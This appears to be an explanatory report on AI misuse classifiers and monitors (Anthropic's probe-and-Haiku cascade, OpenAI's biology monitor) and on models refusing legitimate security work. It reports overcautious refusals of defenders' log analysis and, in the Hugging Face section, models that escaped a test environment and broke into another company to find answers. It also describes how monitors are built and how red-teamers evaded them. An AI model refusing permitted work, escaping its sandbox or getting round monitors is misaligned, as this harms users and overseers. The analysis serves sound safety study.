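A reply may contain hundreds of tokens, and the probe scores every one. If a single high score could stop the reply, many harmless ones would never reach the end. During training, the researchers therefore replaced each score with the average of the latest 16:

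*z̄*(*t*) = [*z*(*t*) + *z*(*t* − 1) + … + *z*(*t* − 15)] / 16

Suppose a student asks about the First World War. Fifteen tokens of the reply score −4, and then the name of a poison gas scores 6. On its own, a score of 6 means a 99.8% probability of harm, which would stop the reply at almost any threshold. But the average is (15 × −4 + 6) / 16, or about −3.4, which means a 3% probability, so the student gets the rest of the answer. If the reply turned into instructions for making the gas, the high scores would continue. Once seven of the latest 16 tokens scored 6, the average would rise above zero.

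Smoothing delays detection by a few tokens. The researchers tried several window lengths and got the best results at around 16 tokens. On live traffic, they use a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because it requires storing only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

### Training the probe on whole exchanges

Each label in the training data applies to a whole exchange, but a harmful reply may open with the same harmless sentences as a harmless one. If training gave every position equal weight, it would push the probe towards assigning those sentences a 50% probability of harm.

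Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by giving more weight to the positions where the probe's score is high:

*w*(*t*) = e^(*z̄*(*t*)/τ) / Σ e^(*z̄*(*s*)/τ)

Loss = Σ *w*(*t*) × *penalty*(*t*)

The sum in the first formula runs over all positions *s* in the exchange, so the weights add up to 1. The penalty is −log *p* if the exchange is harmful and −log(1 − *p*) if it is harmless, where *p* is the probability calculated from the smoothed score. The constant τ controls how strongly the loss favours high-scoring positions, and the researchers set it to 1.

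An exchange with only three positions shows the effect. Suppose the smoothed scores are −4, −4 and 3.

| | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| The exchange is harmful | 2.69 | 0.06 |
| The exchange is harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, these are good scores, because they stay low during the harmless opening and rise when the harm begins. Equal weights penalise the probe heavily for its low scores in the opening, while the new weights hardly penalise it. If the exchange is harmless, the score of 3 is a false alarm that might have cut off the reply, and the new weights make the loss about three times as large as it is under equal weights. The new weights therefore train the probe to score high somewhere in a harmful exchange and low throughout a harmless one.

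The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges from people whose attempts had never been used to train a classifier. They set each detector's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Smoothing and weighting each lowered the attack success rate. Using both worked best, and also did better than the method from the 2025 classifiers, which trained on the highest score so far. When the probe used activations from all the layers, the attack success rate was about 1.4%, which was better than the small language model from the first cascade and almost as good as Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, so a threshold that suits general chat may be too strict for a chemistry department.

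### Combining the two scores

When the probe's score crosses the screening threshold, the software sends the exchange to Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

A strong enough score from either the probe or Haiku can outweigh the other score. Suppose the system blocks any reply when the final score is above zero, and the probe gives an exchange a score of 2. If Haiku gives it −5, the final score is −1.15 and the reply continues. If Haiku gives it 3, the final score is 2.45 and the system blocks the reply.

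Combining the probe with Haiku helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less closely with Haiku's than the two language models' scores agreed with each other, and together the probe and Haiku let through fewer attacks than either did alone. The researchers chose each pair's weights on the same data they used to measure success, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. But equal weights for the probe and Haiku worked nearly as well, so this probably matters little.

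In the cascade, Haiku classifies only the exchanges that the probe flags, so an attempt with a low enough probe score will succeed even if Haiku would have easily detected it. The operator can catch more of these attempts by lowering the screening threshold, but this requires more computing.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, argues that attackers will find a model's activations much harder to manipulate than its final output. This is plausible, since a model could not answer a request well if its activations didn't reflect what the request meant. But the red-teamers attacked the probe and Haiku together, so their results don't show how hard the probe alone is to evade.

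### A month of live traffic

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system in a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaning that it scored real exchanges but its decisions didn't affect what users saw. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to Haiku. The complete system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges, or about one in every 110 escalated, and would have blocked these if its decisions had taken effect.

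The paper defines the 0.05% as the share of all queries that the system refused, which is a flag rate. Anthropic's summary instead describes it as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it a false positive rate. The 500 blocks may include real jailbreak attempts, but Anthropic has not published how many, so readers can't calculate the false positive rate from the flag rate.

| Real attempts among the 500 blocks | False alarms | False positive rate | Precision |
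|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.05% | 0% |
| 250 | 250 | 0.025% | 50% |
| 450 | 50 | 0.005% | 90% |

If nearly all the traffic is harmless, the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. That is good, and better than the 0.08% that the medical training chatbot's detector would need for half its alarms to be right when one message in 1,000 is an attempt. But the true false positive rate could be ten times lower, because a few hundred real attempts per million messages could account for most of the flags. The same number of attempts would hardly change the flag rate of a detector that wrongly flags 1% of messages. Here, it would determine whether a reviewer should believe an alarm.

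A flag rate also doesn't show how many attempts got through. A system that never blocked anything would have a flag rate of zero and let every attempt through. If a million exchanges contained 1,000 real attempts, 500 blocks would stop at most half of them.

### The four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues compare the four systems on cost, resistance to red-teaming and refusals. The table adds the counts behind the red-teaming rates.

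| System | Computing, relative to the older system | High-risk weaknesses found | Weaknesses per 1,000 queries | Refusal rate on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system (separate prompt and reply classifiers) | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
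| Final system (probe and Haiku 4.5) | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the saving in computing. The system uses 3.5% as much computing as the older classifiers. Anthropic estimates that running it on Claude Opus 4 traffic would add roughly 1% to the computing the model itself uses.

The improvement in refusals is less impressive than Anthropic's summary suggests. The summary reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper. The version of the older system in this table refused only 0.073%, and the drop from that rate was about a third. The final system also refused more than the two before it. The paper is unclear about when these rates were measured. According to the main text, the 0.05% comes from the month of shadow deployment, but according to an appendix, the rates come from the first week after each system went live.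 The traffic probably differed from one system to the next, so small differences in the last column mean little.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. That is almost two a minute, so they probably used software to send many of them. They found one high-risk weakness, which took 30 hours to find. They found no strategy that got the system to answer all eight questions in at least half as much detail as an unprotected model.

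Because only one weakness was found, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per 1,000 queries. That range includes the rates for all the other systems. If the final system were no stronger than the oldest one, it would still have done this well about 15% of the time. On the other hand, these red-teamers had some advantages. Anthropic had raised the maximum reward to $35,000, paid more for strategies that worked on every question, and given participants sample questions with the grading criteria. It had also replaced four of the eight questions, so the comparison with the earlier systems is less direct.

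Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the cascade of two language models, but experts working outside the programme found one, using automated tools and considerable effort. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., May 2026) reported an automated attack that evaded Anthropic's deployed classifiers in at least 92% of tested cases. A low rate of weaknesses found in the bounty programme is therefore not good evidence that the classifiers can withstand well-equipped attackers.

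Cunningham and colleagues found during development that bugs in the surrounding software could also let harmful replies through, however good the classifier was. They recommend testing the whole system end to end. They also recommend repeating human red-teaming regularly, because a classifier can overfit to a fixed set of test prompts.

### OpenAI's topic filter

OpenAI described a different two-stage monitor in its August 2025 safety report for GPT-5. The first stage is a fast classifier that determines only whether the content is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model decides whether the reply falls into any of OpenAI's categories of dangerous biological information, and so whether the user may see it. The monitor covers user messages, calls to outside tools and the final reply.

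Anthropic's probe estimates whether an exchange is harmful, while OpenAI's first stage only identifies its topic. A question about photosynthesis would go to OpenAI's reasoning model but probably not to Anthropic's second classifier. OpenAI's first stage therefore passes on many harmless exchanges, and checking them takes a lot of compute on a service with many biologists.

The topic filter does not have to recognise the jailbreak. A persona prompt that nobody has seen before will still trigger it if the conversation is visibly about viruses. It could fail if the user disguised the subject, although the reply might then reveal the subject. An operator would also need a filter for each dangerous subject. A filter for computer security would work poorly because it would send much of what programmers ask to the second classifier.

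OpenAI published recall and precision for both stages.

| Stage | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic filter | Tell biology from other subjects | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning model | Tell dangerous biology from other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

OpenAI tested the reasoning model on deliberately difficult examples, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so it should do better on ordinary attempts. If both recall figures applied to the same attempts and the errors were independent, the two stages together would catch about 80%. OpenAI favoured recall, accepting that the monitor will sometimes block safe uses. As with other detectors, precision would be lower on traffic with a smaller share of dangerous requests.

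OpenAI also had 19 people with doctorates in biology spend about 380 hours attacking the model. They reported 46 possible jailbreaks. Three of these produced specific information that would be useful in practice, and OpenAI says its monitor would have blocked them. In a separate contest on Gray Swan's platform, participants submitted 277 jailbreak reports from 28,367 attempts. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and found that the monitor would have blocked 58. It attributed the other two to grading errors.

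These results suggest that the monitor stops most, but not all, of what gets past refusal training. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had access to non-public details of the monitor and found one jailbreak that evaded every layer. OpenAI was still fixing this when it published the report. It argued that anyone developing such a jailbreak on the live service would have set off many alarms, which would have led to a ban.

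### Probes and unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak

A probe learns from examples, so it may fail on kinds of jailbreak the examples don't include. Fomin's probes, described earlier, lost some accuracy on new collections of prompts. Two academic studies of activations are relevant to this problem, though neither tested Anthropic's system.

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) built 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods and sent them to five small open models. They then trained probes to predict whether an attempt would succeed from the activations at the last token of the prompt. Half the examples in each dataset were successes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the training and test sets contained the same attack methods, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least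 70% on the other two.

The researchers then took the ten most successful methods and held out each one in turn from the probe's training data. Average accuracy on the held-out method was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing, except for a Mistral model that the researchers describe as having had no safety training. A probe can do worse than guessing if a feature associated with success in the familiar attacks is associated with failure in the new one. The researchers conclude that different jailbreaks work through different features of the prompt, so there may be no single pattern for a probe to learn.

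This is a warning for anyone who relies on a probe, but Anthropic's wouldn't necessarily do as badly. Kirch and colleagues' probes, like Johnson and Kagal's classifiers, predicted whether an attempt would succeed, not whether a prompt was an attempt. Their input also ended before the reply began. Anthropic's probe checks the exchange for harm and keeps running as the model answers. Two attacks with nothing in common in their prompts may lead to similar instructions for making a weapon, in which case the activations during the reply could be similar too.

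Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, compressed the activations of eight open models and trained simple classifiers to separate jailbreak prompts from harmless ones. The two kinds of prompt were easy to tell apart in all eight, often from the early layers. The jailbreak prompts were mainly persona prompts, role play and instructions to ignore the rules, so the study shows that activations can reveal familiar kinds of jailbreak but doesn't establish whether they can reveal others.

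In a second experiment, Kadali and Papalexakis used the classifiers to intervene in a version of Llama 3.1 with its safety training removed. They skipped any layer whose activations looked like those of a jailbreak. Of 100 jailbreak prompts, 78 did not produce a harmful answer, and the model still answered 94 of 100 harmless prompts properly. Garbled text counted as a successful defence. They don't report how many of the jailbreak prompts worked without the intervention, so some of the 78 may have failed anyway.

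Most of the 22 prompts that still worked used personas or role play, which the training data covered well. Kadali and Papalexakis suggest that these prompts repeat their instructions so often that they still have some effect when the software skips a few of the model's layers. A defence based on activations can therefore fail on familiar jailbreaks as well as new ones.

Anthropic's test falls between these two. The 7,000 exchanges came from people whose attempts the researchers had not used in training, but different people often try the same tricks. A stronger test would be to leave a whole family of attacks out of the training data and measure how many of those attacks the complete system catches at its live thresholds.

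### Changes since January 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a more capable model with much broader classifiers. At launch, the classifiers blocked almost all questions about biology and many about computer security. The newsletter *Understanding AI* wrote in *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* that the model's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model.

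Anthropic also stopped blocking requests that a classifier flags, and now has a less capable model answer them. False alarms do less harm this way, so the company can tolerate more of them. The rate of these "fallbacks" is therefore not comparable with the 0.05% from December. At first, when users asked for help with AI research, Anthropic weakened some answers without telling them. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reports that after complaints, Anthropic switched to a classifier for these requests too.

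Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier may then reach only harmless material. With a larger margin, an attacker has to get further past the classifier to reach anything dangerous, but the classifier also flags more legitimate users.

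Days after Fable 5 launched, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. The government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone from June 12 until July 1. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and concluded that the bypass had breached only the safety margin. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. The 99% figure doesn't measure how well the classifier handles other techniques.

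Anthropic has also begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The proposed scale rates how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many different tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon bypass would score low on what it adds to existing tools, while a universal jailbreak that anyone could copy from a forum would score high on at least the range of tasks and ease of finding it. Anthropic is also setting up a team to monitor the main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock.

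For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop activity that may be unauthorised, introduced further protections against misuse, and limited access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

By August, Anthropic was trying to reduce false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company rewrote its biology classifier's list of permitted and forbidden content to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model, Opus 5, fell by about 85%. Fable 5 now usually answers questions about symptoms or lab results, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. On September 1, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could also see roughly 60%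 fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

An 85% drop in fallbacks could mean that the classifier has become better at telling harmless questions from dangerous ones, or that it just flags fewer requests. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it did not publish what share of them the old and new versions miss.

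## Security staff refused by their own AI tools

In July 2026, safeguards designed to stop hackers hindered people investigating a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for anyone to download.

### The breach at Hugging Face

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder, an AI agent, used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, collected login credentials, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The log of its actions contained more than 17,000 events. The security team wanted language models to read the log, reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the agent had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

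Hugging Face's team first tried leading commercial models. Its requests contained real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the system that controlled the attack, and the providers' safeguards blocked them. The team then ran the analysis on the company's own computers with GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model on its own computers also kept the credentials in the log inside the company.

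*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models that refused were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they "refused a large part of that work". This detail comes from Hugging Face's technical report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The first disclosure did not name the models, give the number of refusals, or explain whether the refusals came from classifiers, which are easier to adjust, or from the models themselves.

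On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was a combination of its own models. During a test of their hacking ability, the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test and left off the classifiers it uses on public versions. In its August technical report, OpenAI concludes that its production safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe. That is plausible, but a safeguard that recognises malicious commands during an attack may also flag them in a log of the attack.

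Shortly before the breach, Anthropic published a detailed account of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers. The account lists log analysis, incident response and reverse-engineering malware as benign uses, and describes any blocks of such work as likely false positives. By that standard, most of the refusals were probably mistakes. But the account also lists building or debugging malware, and running the channels that control it, as prohibited uses. Hugging Face's requests were for permitted work, but the material they contained was full of signs of prohibited activity. A classifier that gave more weight to the material than to the request would have blocked them.

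### When honest and dishonest users write the same thing

Penetration testing, bug bounties and writing exploits are harder to classify than reading a log. Anthropic classes them as high-risk dual use, meaning that both defenders and attackers do them. It says that whether the work is legitimate or criminal depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation. Anthropic expects Fable 5 to block this work until the company has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.

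When defenders and attackers send the same message, its text can't be used to tell them apart. Suppose 99,000 defenders and 1,000 attackers send identical requests. A classifier that gives each text a fixed score must block all of them or none. A model that randomly refuses this request 30% of the time will refuse about 29,700 defenders and 300 attackers. Further training can change the refusal rate, but it will change for both groups.

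Real requests from attackers and defenders are rarely identical, and other activity on an account may contradict a user's claim to have permission, as it did for some criminals. A defender who opens a new account during an emergency and pastes in a log provides much less evidence of their intent. An attacker could paste in the same kind of log to find out why an intrusion had failed.

### How often models refuse defenders

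*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem with 2,390 conversations from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, all of which were legitimate. The rate was 6.6% for Meta's Llama 3.3, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The study identified refusals by text patterns and also counted deflections and vague advice, so some of the 12.2% were poor answers rather than outright refusals.

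The refusal rate depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Looking for vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Hugging Face ran into trouble with log analysis, which shows that the name of a task is a poor predictor of refusal. Its log was full of working attack code, whereas a routine server log contains little that looks dangerous. The models in the study also date from 2024.

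The models refused 21.8% of requests that stated a legitimate purpose with phrases such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6% of the others. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate such statements with jailbreak attempts. Attackers in the Talos logs often got help after making similar claims, so models can err by accepting false claims as well as by rejecting true ones.

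The evidence that the statement itself caused refusals is weaker than it first appears. Students may have been more likely to explain themselves when they were asking for something that sounded dangerous. To check, the researchers removed the statements from refused requests, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Their description suggests that they reran only the refused requests. If so, some would have been answered the second time by chance, and no answered request could have become a refusal, so the rate could have fallen even if the statements had no effect. The study's highest refusal rate, 50% for requests with both a claim of authorisation and a word such as "exploit", seems to be based on only about ten conversations.

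Suspicious vocabulary and claims of authorisation were poor predictors of refusal. A classifier using them ranked a refused request above an answered one only 57% of the time, barely better than guessing. A classifier using a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning did so 83% of the time. Avoiding a few alarming words may therefore not help a defender much, because the request as a whole still resembles an attacker's.

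Fable 5 launched with unusually strict classifiers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that it refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the company Vals AI. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, it refused about 35%, in some cases labelling science questions "cybersecurity or biology" and switching to a weaker model partway through. These tests don't sample what customers ask, so they don't show how often ordinary users met refusals. SC Media reported that Anthropic called the safeguards "still stricter than would be ideal" at launch. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, complained that Fable rejected even harmless tasks such as reading a blog post.

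The problem extended beyond one company. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports that both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused a team's security requests, including one to scan software called OpenWorker.

### The "safety penalty"

*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) is named for the time defenders lose when a model refuses legitimate security work. Bianco works for Cisco Talos, part of a company that sells security products. Bianco argues that many security teams now depend on a few companies' models and that every refusal sends an analyst back to doing the work by hand, while attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse. Bianco thinks the delays were once worth accepting in exchange for better models, but that downloadable models have now closed most of the gap in reasoning ability. Bianco therefore recommends that security teams track how often their models refuse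 and keep a less restricted one ready.

Hugging Face similarly advised defenders to test a model on their own computers before an emergency, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, was more critical. In an interview for *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), Delangue objected to tools that flag the customer's account or refuse to examine malicious code during an incident. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, used the case to argue against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle.

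Unrestricted models are easy to find. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July Hugging Face was hosting more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. That number is weak evidence of how capable the models are or how many criminals use them.

Refusals slow some attackers down too, so Bianco's claim that attackers face no penalty at all is overstated. Talos's own study of prompt logs, published the same month, includes a criminal who spent a long time trying to get a commercial model to comply before giving up and switching. Other criminals used commercial models despite the refusals, presumably because they found those models better or more convenient.

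Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss, because attackers couldn't get that help elsewhere. It considers it beneficial for Fable to find and fix vulnerabilities that many models can already find. It also accepts some wrongful refusals as part of the safety margin described earlier.

This is a good reason to restrict rare abilities, but a poor one for refusing to analyse Hugging Face's log, because a downloadable model did that work and an attacker could have used one too. The refusal delayed the defender and protected almost nothing. Bianco's comparison with open models doesn't apply to abilities that only the best models have, and removing the safeguards on those abilities for everyone would help attackers as well as defenders.

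The strict safeguards may also have kept some attackers away. Only one case of misuse in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or the more powerful Mythos-class models, and in that case someone used a model's answers to train another model. But Fable 5 was available for only about two of the nine months the report covers, and the report includes only notable cases that Anthropic caught.

### Checking identity outside the conversation

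When a defender and an attacker send the same request, the operator needs information that a user can't make up in a prompt to tell them apart. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which is open to individuals and organisations, checks users before they send their requests. According to OpenAI, approval is not automatic, and reviewers may ask about an organisation's security capabilities, its planned defensive work and the account it will use.

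OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how responses differ by access level, using a request to write working exploit code for a published flaw. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 blocked the request or offered safer help, such as a tool to check for vulnerable versions. For an approved user, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but declined to run the exploit against a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group for work such as penetration testing, wrote a program for attacking live addresses and tried it successfully on a local test server. OpenAI trained that version mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

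Approved users also get fewer refusals for malware analysis and for checking that a fix works. The safeguards still block stealing credentials, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems. OpenAI monitors for misuse and requires stronger protection against stolen logins, since a hijacked account would give an attacker the owner's permissions.

Verification works by creating a group of users with a smaller share of attackers. If the programme admits 80% of the 99,000 defenders and 5% of the 1,000 attackers in the earlier example, about one in 1,600 of the people admitted is an attacker, down from one in 100, so the operator can reasonably answer the request. But 19,800 defenders remain outside the programme, where attackers now make up nearly one in 20 people. An operator that responds by tightening the rules for everyone outside will make things worse for students, small charities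 and others who can't easily prove what they do.

Those admission rates are invented. OpenAI's announcement does not include real rates, the number of legitimate applicants the company rejected, or the number of members who misused their access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

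Hugging Face joined the programme only after the attack. A company that applies during a break-in may have to wait for a reviewer while the intruder is still at work, so verification is much more useful when arranged in advance. An identity check also can't show whether a particular job is authorised. A qualified tester may attack a system that the client doesn't own, and OpenAI acknowledges that wider access will depend on knowing which systems members are targeting as well as who they are.

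Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards. Anthropic initially released it only to a small number of partners for defensive work. In September, Anthropic also introduced a system for businesses that combines automated monitoring with a promise not to retain their data, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*. The system could reassure a company whose logs contain passwords, but keeping less data makes it harder for a provider to investigate an account later.

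### Writers and role-players

Fiction creates the same difficulty, since a novelist and a poisoner can ask for the same scene. Role-play is also common in harmless use. Most opening messages in the WildChat sample described earlier asked for creative writing or similar help, although only some of those would have involved playing a character. Defenders use roles too. Campbell and colleagues point out that a company's standing instructions may call its security agent an authorised threat analyst, which combines a role with a claim of permission. If the model refuses a request, a person can reword it, but an agent may fail without anyone noticing.

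A detector that treated all role-play as suspicious would mostly catch innocent people. The table assumes that 1,000 of a million conversations are jailbreak attempts and that 510 of those use a role or a story, the same proportion as in the Rome challenge. The first detector flags all role-play. The second also catches all 510 attempts, which is a generous assumption, but wrongly flags only 6.9% of harmless role-play, SelfGuard's rate on its test prompts.

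| Share of conversations that are innocent role-play | Innocent users flagged by the first detector | Precision | Innocent users flagged by the second detector | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 9% | 345 | 60% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 1% | 3,450 | 13% |
| 30% | 300,000 | 0.2% | 20,700 | 2% |

The first row might suit an assistant that people use mainly for office work, and the last row a storytelling service. The same detector could be tolerable on one and useless on the other. Both detectors would also miss the 490 attempts that don't use role-play.

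If the detector checks every message, longer stories are more likely to trigger a false alarm. With a 1% chance of a false alarm per message and independent errors, a harmless role-play of 50 messages would have about a 39% chance of at least one interruption. In practice the errors probably aren't independent, because some stories, such as one about a poisoner, may set off the detector repeatedly while others never do.

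Identity checks would help novelists much less than security staff. Fiction has no equivalent of a testing contract, and a working poison recipe is just as dangerous in a published author's book as anywhere else. But novelists rarely need the recipe to work, whereas security analysts may need a real exploit. For fiction, the operator can therefore ignore the role and check the reply for usable instructions. A murderer in the story can still describe a poisoning, as long as the recipe would not work.
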